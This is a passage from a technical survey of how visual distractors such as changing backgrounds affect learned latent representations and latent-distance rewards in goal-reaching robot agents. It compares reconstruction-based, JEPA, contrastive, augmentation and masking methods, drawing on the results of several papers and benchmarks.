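In new scenes, Skew-Fit's error was 1.6 to 3.4 times that of an agent trained in a single scene. PA-SF removed between half and two thirds of the excess error. It has the robot replay the same actions in every training scene, which yields images of nearly the same state against different backgrounds. One loss term pulls the latents of these matching images together, and another pushes the latents of randomly chosen images apart so that they don't all become alike. The decoder also receives the scene's number, so it can reconstruct the background without information from the latent.

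Giving the decoder the scene number was not enough to keep the background out of the latents. When Han and colleagues tried the modified decoder on the door task without the two extra loss terms, the agent performed well in the training scenes, but the same state still received clearly different latents against different backgrounds. An encoder may keep the background even when the decoder no longer needs it. This weakens the argument for CC-RIG, which also gives its decoder the background separately and relies on a penalty on information to keep it out of z. Nair and colleagues checked the separation by generating images from the codes, which is less direct than measuring how far z moves when only the background changes.

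PA-SF has the same weakness as CC-RIG with changing distractors. Because the method combines reconstruction with latent matching, Han and colleagues needed still backgrounds during training to keep the optimisation stable, and could use videos only in the tests. The decoder can use a scene number to draw the right wallpaper, but the number doesn't identify the current frame of a video.

### Distractors as practice goals

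Distractors can also mislead an agent when it chooses which goals to practise. Skew-Fit gives more weight to images to which its autoencoder assigns lower probability, which encourages the agent to explore. A screen showing random pictures keeps producing improbable images, so the agent may keep choosing them as goals without ever learning to reproduce them.

*GRIMGEP* (Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer, 2020) tests this in a simulated environment where the agent moves a gripper through a start room, a room with a movable object, and a room with a television. Closing the gripper in the television room turns the television on. The television then jumps to a random place at every step, and the background takes on one of five colours chosen for that episode. All 25 test goals are in the object room, so time spent on the television is wasted. Unlike the ducks in the formal definition of an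 exogenous distractor, the television responds to the agent, which can turn it on but can't control where it appears.

Skew-Fit chose most of its goals from the room with the television on, and its performance on the test goals suffered. Kovač and colleagues suggest that when one background colour looked new, Skew-Fit trained its autoencoder heavily on it, which made another colour look new. A second method, which favoured images the agent had rarely seen, also chose many goals with the television on. A version of RIG with no preference for novelty failed because most of its goals came from the easy start room.

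GRIMGEP, the proposed remedy, favours goals on which the agent's performance is changing. A small additional autoencoder compresses the images the agent has seen, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into groups. For each group, GRIMGEP compares the agent's average performance in the first and second halves of its history. It mostly picks groups with a large difference, because the difference is close to zero for goals that the agent has already mastered or can't learn. Skew-Fit or another method then chooses a goal within the group.

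With this addition, both novelty-seeking methods practised more in the object room and performed much better. When Kovač and colleagues chose groups at random instead, the agents returned to the television more often, because its varied images formed many separate groups. With GRIMGEP, the version of RIG that doesn't seek novelty also concentrated on the object room, but its performance did not improve much.

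GRIMGEP does not change the reward. It also uses latent distance to measure the agent's performance, so a distractor that corrupts the distance could also corrupt the estimate of progress. An agent that has learned to avoid the television during practice would still have trouble with a user's goal image that included one.

### Reconstruction in recent agents

Researchers still build goal-reaching agents on autoencoders. *Imagine Beyond!* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2025) describes DRAG, which, like RIG, draws practice goals from the latent space of a variational autoencoder. DRAG adds a network that gives more weight to images the autoencoder models poorly, so that the latent space covers places the agent has rarely visited. In tests on four mazes and a robot arm confined by brick walls, DRAG reached more of the available goals than RIG or Skew-Fit.

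These tests include no visual distractors. In the mazes, only the position of a red dot changes from image to image. A changing background could cause two problems. DRAG's reward is sparse, so if the background never matched, the agent might never receive a reward. Its weighting scheme might also be as vulnerable to a television in the scene as Skew-Fit's, which Castanet and colleagues show to be a special case of the same approach.

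Dreamer, a family of latent world models, also learns by reconstructing images. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) trains a goal-reaching policy on trajectories imagined by a Dreamer-based model. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) points out that the reconstruction term encourages DreamerV3 to retain irrelevant visual detail when its images are corrupted. Removing the term doesn't fully solve the problem, since an encoder trained without it still receives the corrupted pixels. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) nevertheless predicts a learned representation instead of reconstructing images.

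*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how much of the image a world model should predict. It derives a bound on planning error that has two parts. As the latent gets longer, the first part shrinks because the latent can represent more of what happens, while the second grows because a larger model needs more data. Predicting the entire image is the extreme case, in which the first part is zero and the second is largest. In the paper's experiments, predicting latents was more robust than predicting images when the observations contained unpredictable content.

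A more recent design keeps reconstruction but represents the background separately. In *Latent Particle World Models*, Daniel, Qi and colleagues (2026) represent an image as a set of "particles", each with a position, size, depth, transparency and appearance, plus a single particle for the background. The encoder computes the background particle from a copy of the image with the visible objects masked out. The decoder renders each particle separately and combines the results into an image. The model learns to divide images this way from unlabeled video. Daniel and colleagues use it for video prediction and for imitating demonstrations, including with goal images, but not for a latent-distance reward. Such a reward could leave out the background particle and compare only the objects. It would still need a way to determine which objects matter, because a person walking behind the robot would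 be represented by particles just as the block is.

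## Predicting in latent space and contrastive learning

A decoder can redraw a background only if the latent describes it. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) has no decoder. It trains an encoder and a predictor together to forecast the latent of the next frame, so the encoder can leave out details of the image. This helps most with unpredictable distractors, such as a lamp that flickers at random. Leaving the lamp out of the latent would increase a decoder's error, but it reduces a JEPA's error because the predictor no longer has to forecast the lamp's next state.

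### The loss and the term against collapse

Write e for the encoder, p for the predictor, and sₜ and aₜ for the image and action at time t. The JEPA loss is

L = E‖p(e(sₜ), aₜ) − e(sₜ₊₁)‖² + λR

The encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, so training can reduce the first term by improving the predictor or by making the latents easier to predict. An encoder that gave every image the same latent would have no prediction error but would be useless, a failure known as collapse. The term R, weighted by λ, prevents this by penalising latents that are too similar.

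LeWorldModel's version of R, called SIGReg, projects a batch of latents onto 1,024 random directions and penalises departures from a standard Gaussian distribution along each one. If the values along every possible direction follow that distribution, the latents as a whole are standard Gaussian too. Maes and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and found that the number of directions hardly mattered, which leaves λ as the only setting to tune. PLDM, an earlier world model that also learns its encoder from pixels, has six to tune.

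This loss discourages the encoder from representing a flickering background, but not one that stays fixed within each episode. If R gives every latent coordinate a variance of 1, and a coordinate has correlation ρ with its own value one frame later, the best linear forecast of its next value from its current one has an expected squared error of 1 − ρ². A background that changes completely at every frame has ρ = 0 and an error of 1. A block's position might have ρ = 0.9 and an error of 0.19, or less if the action explains the movement. A tablecloth that stays the same throughout each episode has ρ = 1 and an error of 0.

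Maes and colleagues mostly tested the favourable case. They measured how much LeWorldModel's prediction error rose when an object suddenly jumped to a random place or changed colour. The jump raised the error significantly in all three tasks, while the colour change raised it less, and not significantly. But the backgrounds in these tasks did not vary between episodes, so the encoder had no background differences to represent.

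### Contrastive learning with neighbouring frames

Contrastive learning prevents collapse by comparison. For each predicted latent ẑ, the latent of the true next frame is the positive, z⁺, and the latents of some other frames are the negatives, z⁻. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is

ℓ = −log [ exp s(ẑ, z⁺) / ( exp s(ẑ, z⁺) + Σ exp s(ẑ, z⁻) ) ]

where s measures similarity, for example by the angle between two latents. The loss is low when the true next frame is easy to pick out from the candidates, which is impossible if all latents are the same. Here time supplies the pairs, whereas other contrastive methods pair two altered copies of one image.

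The negatives usually come from other episodes, so an encoder can use a background that stays fixed within an episode as a shortcut. If the tablecloth is red in one episode, it is red in both the current frame and the next one, while the frames from other episodes show blue and green cloths. An encoder that represents only the cloth's colour can identify the correct next frame without any information about the block.

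### Why copying the background is enough

In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) proved that a JEPA can reach zero loss this way. They considered two versions. One, called SimCLR after an image-learning method, uses InfoNCE. The other uses VICReg, which penalizes latent coordinates that vary too little across a batch and pairs of coordinates that are correlated.

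Suppose the background is random noise that stays the same within an episode. Let the encoder copy some of the noise values into the latent and ignore everything else, and let the predictor return its input unchanged.

1. The noise is the same in the next frame, so the prediction error is zero.
2. The noise differs between episodes, so each coordinate varies across the batch. If the noise is strong enough, the variance penalty is zero.
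3. The noise values are independent of one another, so the coordinates are uncorrelated and the last penalty is zero too.

For SimCLR, Sobal and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that, with unlimited negatives, InfoNCE is lowest when the latents in each pair point the same way and all the latents together spread evenly over all directions. Latents that copy Gaussian noise meet both conditions.

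The proof shows that a latent can leave out the task without doing worse on the training objective, but not that training must produce such a latent. If actions determine how an object moves, the predictor can forecast the object's position equally well, so a latent that used a few coordinates to encode it could score about the same. Only an experiment can show which solution training finds.

### The moving-dot experiment

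Sobal and colleagues made 17-frame videos, each 28 by 28 pixels, of a single dot moving in a square. Each action gives the dot's displacement. They added a background of either random pixel noise or small photographs, which stayed fixed for the whole video or changed at every frame. A coefficient α set the brightness of the noise relative to the dot.

Sobal and colleagues trained each model on 1 million videos, without rewards. The model then encoded only the first frame and predicted the later latents from the actions. To test whether these latents contained the dot's position, they froze the model and trained a linear probe, a single linear layer that estimates the position from the latent. They tried 100 settings for every method at each type and level of noise, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the failures.

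With changing noise, every method located the dot well. Both JEPAs did so without retuning, but reconstruction needed new settings for changing pixel noise. With fixed noise, both JEPAs failed, whether the background was pixel noise or a photograph. Reconstruction worked in every condition up to α = 1.5, where the brightest possible noise pixel is 1.5 times as bright as the centre of the dot. Inverse dynamics, which trains the encoder by predicting the action from the latents before and after it, worked in all conditions.

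A failed probe is a serious problem for latent distance, because the distance can't reward the agent for moving the dot if the latent contains almost nothing about the dot's position. We learn much less about the distance from a successful probe. Reconstruction probably benefited from having 512 latent numbers for a 784-pixel image, which left room for both the dot and much of the noise.

A second experiment used three dots, each in its own colour channel. The actions controlled one dot, another moved at random, and the third stayed still during each video. The table gives the probe's error for a square with sides of length 1.

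| Method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Still dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Training on the true positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The JEPAs captured the still dot but largely missed the controlled one, even without noise. SimCLR's error on both moving dots was close to 0.180, about the lowest possible without knowing how a dot moved. Its latent apparently recorded roughly where each dot started but not how the actions moved the controlled one. Inverse dynamics tracked the controlled dot but was hardly better than guessing on the still one, because a still dot gives no information about the action. Ignoring the still dot helps if it represents a stain on the table,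 but not if it represents the place where the robot has to put something, in which case it does harm.

### Taking negatives from the same episode

The contrastive shortcut depends on the negatives having different backgrounds. If all the candidates come from one episode, they share the same background, and an encoder that represents only the background gives them all the same similarity. With one positive and 16 negatives, its loss is log 17, or about 2.83, the same as for a constant encoder. To do better, the encoder must represent something that changes during the episode.

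In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) tested this change on the moving dot and on real video of a swinging pendulum. Fixed noise again pushed the probe's error toward that of random guessing when the negatives came from other episodes. When they came from the same episode, the error stayed close to that of a network trained on the true positions, at every strength of fixed noise they tried.

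For the pendulum, they also trained an encoder with two latent dimensions so they could plot the latents. Without noise, the latents formed a ring, with the pendulum's angle changing smoothly around it. With fixed noise and negatives from other episodes, the ring broke into clusters, one for each episode. Each episode still traced an arc that followed the pendulum's motion, but the arcs did not line up. A latent distance might therefore still be informative if the goal image came from the same episode, but would be badly misleading if it came from another. Using negatives from the same episode restored the ring, even though the loss then never directly compares frames from different episodes.

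Gulati and Nemenman also varied how long the noise persisted. With the usual negatives, the error grew steadily with persistence, so a slowly changing background does harm even though it isn't fixed. With same-episode negatives, the error was low for very brief noise and for fixed noise, and peaked when the noise lasted about as long as an episode. Longer episodes shrank this peak but didn't remove it, and they didn't help the usual method with fixed noise.

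The remedy requires each episode to cover much of what the system can do. If a robot hardly moves the block, the frames contain few differences worth learning. If a motion repeats, the loss may push apart two frames that show the same state. The loss also no longer rewards the encoder for representing things that matter but stay fixed within an episode, such as maze walls that differ between episodes.

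Other researchers have had to mix the two kinds of negatives carefully. In *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (2025), which learns to solve puzzles such as Rubik's Cube, the proportion of same-episode negatives was critical to performance, and several simpler ways of adding them worked poorly. One explanation in the paper is that a frame used only as a negative is pushed away from others without being pulled toward anything, so its latent can drift arbitrarily far. *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (2023) uses a milder version for robots, taking half of each training batch from recordings in their stored order so that many recordings of the same scene appear together. The paper explains that with ordinary shuffling, the model would learn to tell tasks apart by which objects were present.

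### Predictive closure

Sobal and colleagues describe JEPAs as focusing on slow features. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, emphasizes predictability instead. In one test, a small image patch was bright or dark at random at every step, and its state determined which action earned a reward. A linear probe on a JEPA's latent correctly identified whether the patch was bright or dark only 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Enlarging the latent from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised this only to 56%. An encoder trained by reconstruction kept the patch perfectly, along with all the irrelevant features.

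Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) argue in *Predictive Closure* that a JEPA won't necessarily discard important features that are unpredictable, because it selects features as a set. A traffic light's next colour may be impossible to predict, but its current colour helps predict whether a waiting cyclist will move. Earlier analyses, such as *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues), assume that features evolve independently, which rules out this kind of connection.

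Let S be a set of features, and Yₜ(S) their values at time t. Levy and colleagues prove that an ideally trained JEPA represents the set that maximises

I(Yₜ(S); Yₜ₊₁(S))

among all the sets that exactly fill the latent's capacity. The quantity I is mutual information, the amount that the current values reveal about the next ones. The proof has three steps. The term against collapse fixes the distribution of the latents, and with it the total information they carry. Given that total, less uncertainty about the next latent means more mutual information. And if the prediction errors are Gaussian and equally large in every coordinate, a smaller squared error means less uncertainty. Without this last assumption, training maximises only a lower bound on the mutual information.

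Maximising this quantity is the same as minimising the sum

H(Yₜ₊₁ | Xₜ) + I(Xₜ; Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ)

where Xₜ is the whole current image. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain about the set's next values even if one knew everything in the image. The second is the useful information in the image that the set leaves out. Noise that changes at every frame adds all of its own uncertainty to the first term and reduces nothing in the second, so the encoder drops it. A fixed background adds nothing to either term, so the encoder can fill its latent with background at no cost. The distractor needn't be large. Levy and colleagues cite an experiment by the Enigma Team (2026) in which even a small fixed pattern took over most of the latent.

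The theory fully explains Sobal and colleagues' results with changing noise but only partly explains their results with fixed noise. Their predictor received the action, which determines the dot's next position. Given the action, neither the dot nor the fixed background adds anything to the sum, so the two should tie. Something outside the theory must break the tie, perhaps that a predictor can copy a fixed background without learning what actions do.

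The theory predicts more than a preference for slow or predictable features, and Levy and colleagues tested this with two small photographs and a "traffic light", a patch that was red or green at random. At every step, a new photograph replaced one of the two. With probability q the light determined which one, and otherwise the choice was random. There was therefore a (1 + q)/2 chance that the light correctly indicated which photograph would be replaced. This provides no information at q = 0, about 0.19 bits at q = 0.5 and a full bit at q = 1, while encoding the light always uses one bit of the latent's capacity. As q rose, probes read the light's colour from the latent more accurately, although its next colour stayed just as unpredictable.

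In another test, the images contained two pairs of photographs, A and B, and C and D. Within each pair, a photograph could be copied to the other position in the next frame. The latent had only three numbers, too few to represent all four photographs. When Levy and colleagues made copying from C to D more reliable, the latent came to represent C and D better and A and B worse, although nothing about A and B had changed. The latent's limited capacity also affected which photographs it represented. They kept A and B the same and enlarged the competing group from 2 to 16 photographs, each as predictable on average as before. The latent represented this group less well as it grew, and at 16 photographs it represented A and B better than the larger group. However, this reversal appeared in only one of three runs when the term against collapse was weaker.

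These tests use artificial images and tiny latents, so they confirm the direction of each effect but not its size in a robot's encoder. They do suggest that a distractor can be harmful even when it changes. *CF-JEPA* (2026), for example, reports that LeWorldModel collapsed on at least one task when moving rectangles appeared in its training scenes. If each frame of a background video largely determines the next, the video's features predict one another and could displace the block, just as C and D displaced A and B. The noise that Sobal and colleagues resampled at every frame is the easiest kind of changing distractor to ignore.

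The encoder can represent only what its input shows, whatever the loss favours. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, point out that LeWorldModel encodes one still frame at a time, so its latents contain no velocity, even if velocity would help prediction. For the same reason, a goal image can't specify that the agent should stop at the goal rather than pass through it.

### Making the latent represent change

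*MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li et al., 2026) adds a loss that makes the encoder represent whatever changes between frames. The method subtracts each frame from the next, which removes any background that stays still, and a second encoder maps the difference image to a latent. A small network predicts this difference latent from the ordinary latents of the two frames, which it can do only if those latents contain what moved. SIGReg keeps the difference latents from collapsing, and a weaker SIGReg term on the ordinary latents preserves information about the static scene. After training, only the ordinary encoder and predictor remain.

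They first compared methods on three simple games. The probe's error is close to 1 if the latent contains nothing about a feature and 0 if the probe recovers it perfectly. In Pong, LeWorldModel's latent encoded the score (0.003) but not the ball (0.999) or the bats (1.002). An encoder with random, untrained weights did far better on the ball (0.143) and the bats (0.093), so training had removed information that was there at the start. In Dino, a game about jumping over cacti, LeWorldModel began to represent the dinosaur early in training and then stopped, but its training loss did not reflect this.

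In Pong, tuning SIGReg to a much larger weight reduced the error on the ball to 0.163. In Dino, even the tuned version missed the cactus (error 0.990). MotionJEPA kept the error below 0.1 on every feature of all three games with one group of settings. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) also found in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* that SIGReg can prevent collapse and still leave physical information out of the latent, especially in highly dynamic scenes.

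Karmann and colleagues then tested planning on four standard tasks, replacing the plain backgrounds with wood grain. Each episode used a different crop of the wood-grain picture, which stayed still throughout the episode. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes with 25-step plans. "SIGReg over time" means that SIGReg treats the frames of all episodes as one batch, so variation within an episode also counts toward the Gaussian distribution.

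| Training method | OGBench-Cube | Push-T | Reacher | Two-Room | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 43.6 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 28.8 | 20.4 |
| LeWorldModel, SIGReg over time | 55.2 | 14.4 | 49.2 | 48.0 | 41.7 |
| Inverse dynamics | 76.0 | 83.6 | 49.2 | 100.0 | 77.2 |
| MotionJEPA | 78.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 99.6 | 81.8 |
| MotionJEPA with inverse dynamics | 80.8 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 100.0 | 86.4 |

LeWorldModel scored 4% on Push-T with a wood background, compared with the 87% that Bhosikar and colleagues measured on the plain version with a separately trained model. The score was low because the latent had lost information needed for the task. On Push-T, a probe's average error in locating the agent was 121 units for LeWorldModel and 8.6 for MotionJEPA. A mismatch between backgrounds is an unlikely cause, because the start and goal images should show the same piece of wood under LeWorldModel's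 protocol.

For the same reason, MotionJEPA's high scores don't show that its latent distance ignores the background. When Karmann and colleagues trained a decoder on the finished latents, it could still reproduce the broad appearance of the wood. They consider this desirable because static parts of a scene may include goals or obstacles. Success fell to a mean of 65.4% when they removed SIGReg from the ordinary latents. But photographing the goal on a different table could still change the distance. Distractors that change over time may be a greater problem, because a video behind the robot or a shaking camera would fill the difference image with irrelevant change, and the new loss would encourage the encoder to represent it. Karmann and colleagues tested planning only with still backgrounds.

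Sobal and colleagues had suggested another approach, a hierarchy of JEPAs. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) built one in *H-JEPA*. Each level has its own latent space and predicts twice as far ahead per step as the level below. One of their tasks contains an irrelevant dot that moves smoothly but occasionally jumps to a random place. The dot's position is predictable over short intervals, and the lowest level, LeWorldModel, represents it. A jump is more likely over longer intervals, and the higher levels represent the dot progressively less while still representing the agent's position.

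A hierarchy that used a single latent space for all levels did about as well on that task, so losing the dot does not seem to explain the improvement in planning. Separate latent spaces helped much more in a maze where a four-legged robot has to walk to a goal. The higher levels drop the fast detail of its leg movements, and using three levels raised success from 18% to 73%.

A hierarchy also doesn't prevent a model from encoding a fixed background. Such a background is as predictable a hundred steps ahead as one step ahead, so it can be encoded at every level. The simulated tests of H-JEPA all used a single unchanging background. For real robot recordings, in which the scene, lighting and objects differ between episodes, the researchers added an inverse-dynamics loss.

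## Augmenting images and randomising scenes

An encoder trained only to compare frames over time can't learn to ignore a tablecloth that stays the same throughout an episode. Augmentation provides examples of what to ignore. The designer alters a training image, for example by changing its colours or blending in another picture, and trains the encoder to give the original and the altered version the same latent, because the agent's state is the same in both. These examples take almost no work to make, and the recorded data need not contain any distractors.

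### Matching an altered image to the original

SODA, a method that Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, introduced, works as follows.

1. It makes an altered copy of a camera image.
2. The encoder and a small network reduce the copy to 100 numbers. A second small network uses these to predict the corresponding numbers for the original.
3. A slowly updated copy of the encoder and the first small network processes the original to produce the target.
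4. SODA scales the prediction and the target to length 1, and training reduces the squared difference between them.
5. The policy shares the encoder but learns from reward on the original images only, so the alterations interfere less with its training.

In the additive latent z = f(x) + h(b), changing the background from b to b′ without changing the task state x shifts the latent by h(b′) − h(b). Matching the two latents perfectly would make h constant across all training backgrounds, so differences among them would no longer affect the latent distance, but training does not determine h for any other background.

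SODA only approximates this, because it compares the outputs of the extra networks, which could remove background information that is still present in the encoder's latent. Matching also permits collapse, since a constant encoder satisfies it perfectly. Hansen and Wang argue that SODA avoids collapse because the slowly moving target makes the constant solution unstable and because the policy needs information to earn reward. The second reason doesn't apply to a goal-image agent that learns its encoder without rewards, so it might need another safeguard, such as LeWorldModel's SIGReg.

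### What the alterations teach

Random cropping cuts a slightly smaller window from the image at a random position. It changes where things appear but hardly changes the background. Hansen and Wang call it a weak augmentation that speeds up learning but contributes little to performance in new surroundings.

Strong augmentations change much more of the image. Random convolution passes it through a network layer with random weights, which changes colours and textures but mostly preserves shapes. Random overlay blends in an unrelated photograph:

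t(s) = (1 − α)s + αp

Here s is the image, p is the photograph and α is usually 0.5. The photograph covers the robot as well as the background, so the result doesn't look like a robot in a new room. The method still works well against new backgrounds, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that agents need strong augmentations of these kinds to cope with them.

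Domain randomisation changes the simulator instead of the finished image. It can vary the lighting, textures and camera position, and the simulator then renders shadows and hidden surfaces consistently. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes domain randomisation from distractors, even though the images can look similar. A designer can choose randomised scenes and generate more at will, while a distractor is a part of the problem that the agent can't control.

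The encoder learns to ignore only the kinds of variation it has seen. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that on a walking task with the harder image rotations, SVEA, a method designed around changes of colour and texture, scored 154, while SADA, which extends SVEA to geometric changes, scored 799. Adding augmentation to an older method gave only 147, so how an agent uses the altered images also matters. However, Hansen and Wang warn that too much randomisation makes reinforcement learning slow and unstable.

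An alteration can also remove something the task requires. If recolouring makes a picture of a red block identical to a picture of a blue one, an encoder that ignores recolouring must give both the same latent, so the latent distance would be the same whichever block the robot had moved to the goal. Cropping carries a similar risk on a plain background, where shifting the picture looks like moving the object. The best augmentation therefore depends on the task. In *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), colour changes worked best for one video game and cropping for another. The paper's algorithm chooses between augmentations during training, but it needs the game's reward to do so.

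### Why CURL keeps the background

CURL (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) uses augmentation for contrastive learning. It treats two random crops of the same short stack of frames as a positive pair, and crops of other stacks in the training batch as negatives. The encoder learns from this comparison and from the task reward at the same time.

The crops are 84 by 84 pixels, cut from images of 100 by 100. Any two crops share at least the central 68 by 68 pixels, or about 66% of each crop, so most of the background is visible in both. If the negatives show other backgrounds, the encoder can pick out the positive by its background, without any information about the robot.

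A changing distractor makes this shortcut easier. Contrastive learning on successive frames discards noise that changes at every frame, but CURL's two crops come from the same moments, so they share the same noise, and the encoder can use it to match them almost perfectly. If every training image has the same background, the shortcut disappears, but CURL still doesn't train the encoder to ignore a new background at test time. Replacing the background in one of the two crops would remove the shared clue.

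*Dream to Generalize* (2025) compared CURL and SODA with its own world model, Dr. G, on backgrounds absent from their training. All the earlier methods tested except SODA scored poorly in the hardest video setting. In a two-dimensional plot of latents for about 15 poses against 40 backgrounds, Dr. G grouped matching poses more closely than CURL or SODA did.

### The Distracting Control Suite

Stone and colleagues built their suite from six tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems, such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged figure walk. They left the physics unchanged and added three kinds of distractor, each with an adjustable strength:

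- The background comes from up to 60 real videos. A fixed background is a single frame, while a changing one plays the video forwards and backwards without cuts.
- The colours of all objects shift by up to β in each colour channel, where β runs from 0 to 1. They either stay at their new values for the episode or drift gradually.
- The camera moves to a new angle and distance and also tilts. At β = 0.2, each angle varies by up to 18 degrees, and the distance lies between 0.9 and 1.3 times the original. The camera can hold this position or wander during the episode.

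Stone and colleagues tested two reinforcement-learning algorithms, SAC and QT-Opt. SAC trains a policy together with a critic, a network that estimates future reward. QT-Opt trains only a critic and uses the cross-entropy method to search for the action with the highest estimate. The researchers ran each algorithm without cropping; with RAD, which trains on one random crop of each image; and with DrQ, which averages the critic's estimates over two crops.

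Agents were first trained without distractors, which were then introduced one kind at a time. The best agents lost half their score when colours shifted by up to 0.6, when the camera setting reached 0.2, or when a new background was blended in at less than 10% strength. Whether the distractor was fixed or changing made no apparent difference.

Training with distractors helped substantially with backgrounds and somewhat with camera changes, but not with colours. More training videos improved performance on unseen videos only up to a point. Agents learned better when backgrounds and cameras changed than when they were fixed, perhaps because each episode showed them more variety. However, *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that drawing a background video from a list at the start of each episode creates spurious correlations between backgrounds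 and rewards.

The main benchmark combines all three kinds during both training and testing. The easy version uses four videos and a strength of 0.1 for colour and camera. The medium version uses eight videos and a strength of 0.2. The table gives mean scores over the six tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Method | No distractors | Easy, fixed | Easy, changing | Medium, fixed | Medium, changing |
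|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 265 | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |
| SAC with RAD | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| SAC with DrQ | 808 | 166 | 199 | 126 | 89 |
| QT-Opt | 372 | 149 | 118 | 109 | 87 |
| QT-Opt with RAD | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |
| QT-Opt with DrQ | 801 | 299 | 265 | 170 | 102 |

Cropping more than doubles the scores without distractors, but it doesn't come close to solving even the easy benchmark. SAC and QT-Opt perform about equally well with cropping and no distractors, but QT-Opt is clearly better with easy, fixed distractors, so results on clean images are a poor guide to which method will work better in a cluttered scene.

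Combining distractors lowers performance more than their separate effects suggest. With medium, changing distractors, QT-Opt with RAD kept 52% of its clean score under camera changes, 91% under colour changes and 83% under new backgrounds. If these effects were independent, it would have kept about 39% under all three, but it kept only 13%, barely better than an agent whose camera faced away from the scene.

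### Training on clean images and testing on new ones

Hansen and Wang's DMControl Generalization Benchmark (DMC-GB) trains agents in one clean scene, then tests them on unseen changes, either random colours or video backgrounds. Any robustness to these changes must therefore come from the augmentations or another part of the method. The easy video setting leaves the original floor visible, while the hard one removes it.

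Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, compared ten methods on five of its tasks. The table averages the scores for five of those methods.

| Method | Random colours | Easy video | Hard video |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 603 | 578 | 129 |
| SODA | 826 | 807 | 428 |
| SVEA | 889 | 848 | 470 |
| SGQN | 845 | 897 | 748 |
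| T2RD | 924 | 900 | 703 |

DrQ uses only weak augmentation and nearly fails on the five hard-video tasks. SVEA uses strong augmentation for the critic's estimates, but not for the targets the critic learns to match. SGQN also trains the encoder to attend to the pixels that most affect the critic's estimate. Wang and colleagues' method, T2RD, divides the latent into a content code and a style code. The content code must match across augmented versions of an image and, together with the action, predict the next content code. The policy receives only the content code. T2RD scores highest on three of the five tasks, but SGQN has the higher average.

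*Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* compares eleven methods on four hard-video tasks. Its own method, ACO-MoE, scored highest on three of them (845, 971 and 920) but only 490 on the fourth, where the agent has to keep an object spinning. An earlier method, SMG, scored 910 on that task and averaged 861 over all four, compared with 807 for ACO-MoE. Comparisons between papers are less reliable than comparisons within them. For example, SODA's score for standing upright against hard video is 771 in one paper and 406 in another.

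DMC-VB poses a different problem because its training recordings already contain the distractors. Ortiz and colleagues trained encoders in several ways, then trained policies on top of them to imitate recorded actions. None of these policies did better than one trained together with its encoder on imitation alone, although those using encoders trained with inverse dynamics came close on the walking and running tasks. The performance gap between policies that saw images and policies that received the true state was small without distractors and large with changing ones.

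Ortiz and colleagues also trained decoders to find out what the latents contained. The encoders trained by imitation and by inverse dynamics discarded the background and the agent's colour. The autoencoder kept the background, even though it was also trained on randomly shifted images. This is further evidence that small shifts don't make an encoder discard the background.

### Removing pixels with a mask

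A mask dims or deletes irrelevant parts of the image before the encoder receives it. In MaDi (Grooten, Tomilin et al., 2024), a small network gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the image by these weights. The network needs no labels showing which pixels matter because it learns from the critic's error, which rises when useful pixels are dimmed and tends to fall when distracting ones are.

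Grooten and colleagues' own experiment shows that MaDi needs augmentation to learn its mask, although they write that the reward alone is enough. On six hard-video tasks, MaDi averaged 664 with random overlays and 183 without them, barely above plain SAC's 175. In a clean training scene, the background never changes, so it doesn't harm the critic. Overlays make irrelevant pixels vary while the correct estimate stays the same, which trains the network to dim those pixels. SVEA, which uses the same overlays without a mask, averaged 481, so the mask improves performance considerably when combined with augmentation.

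MaDi was also tested on a real robot arm that had to bring its camera close to a red circle on a screen. Near the end of an episode, MaDi earned 1.95 reward per step on a plain screen and 0.74 with unseen videos playing, compared with 1.18 and 0.47 for SVEA. It scored slightly lower with random convolution than with overlays, even though convolution produced clearer-looking masks. This may be because convolution changes colours, and the task requires the robot to recognise red.

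The altered image can also mislead the masking network. In *DeGuV*, Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025) avoid this by computing the mask from a depth camera, whose readings don't change when the colours do. They found that this improved both learning speed and performance in new scenes. A depth image should make it easy to ignore a video on a flat wall, but it would still show a person walking past.

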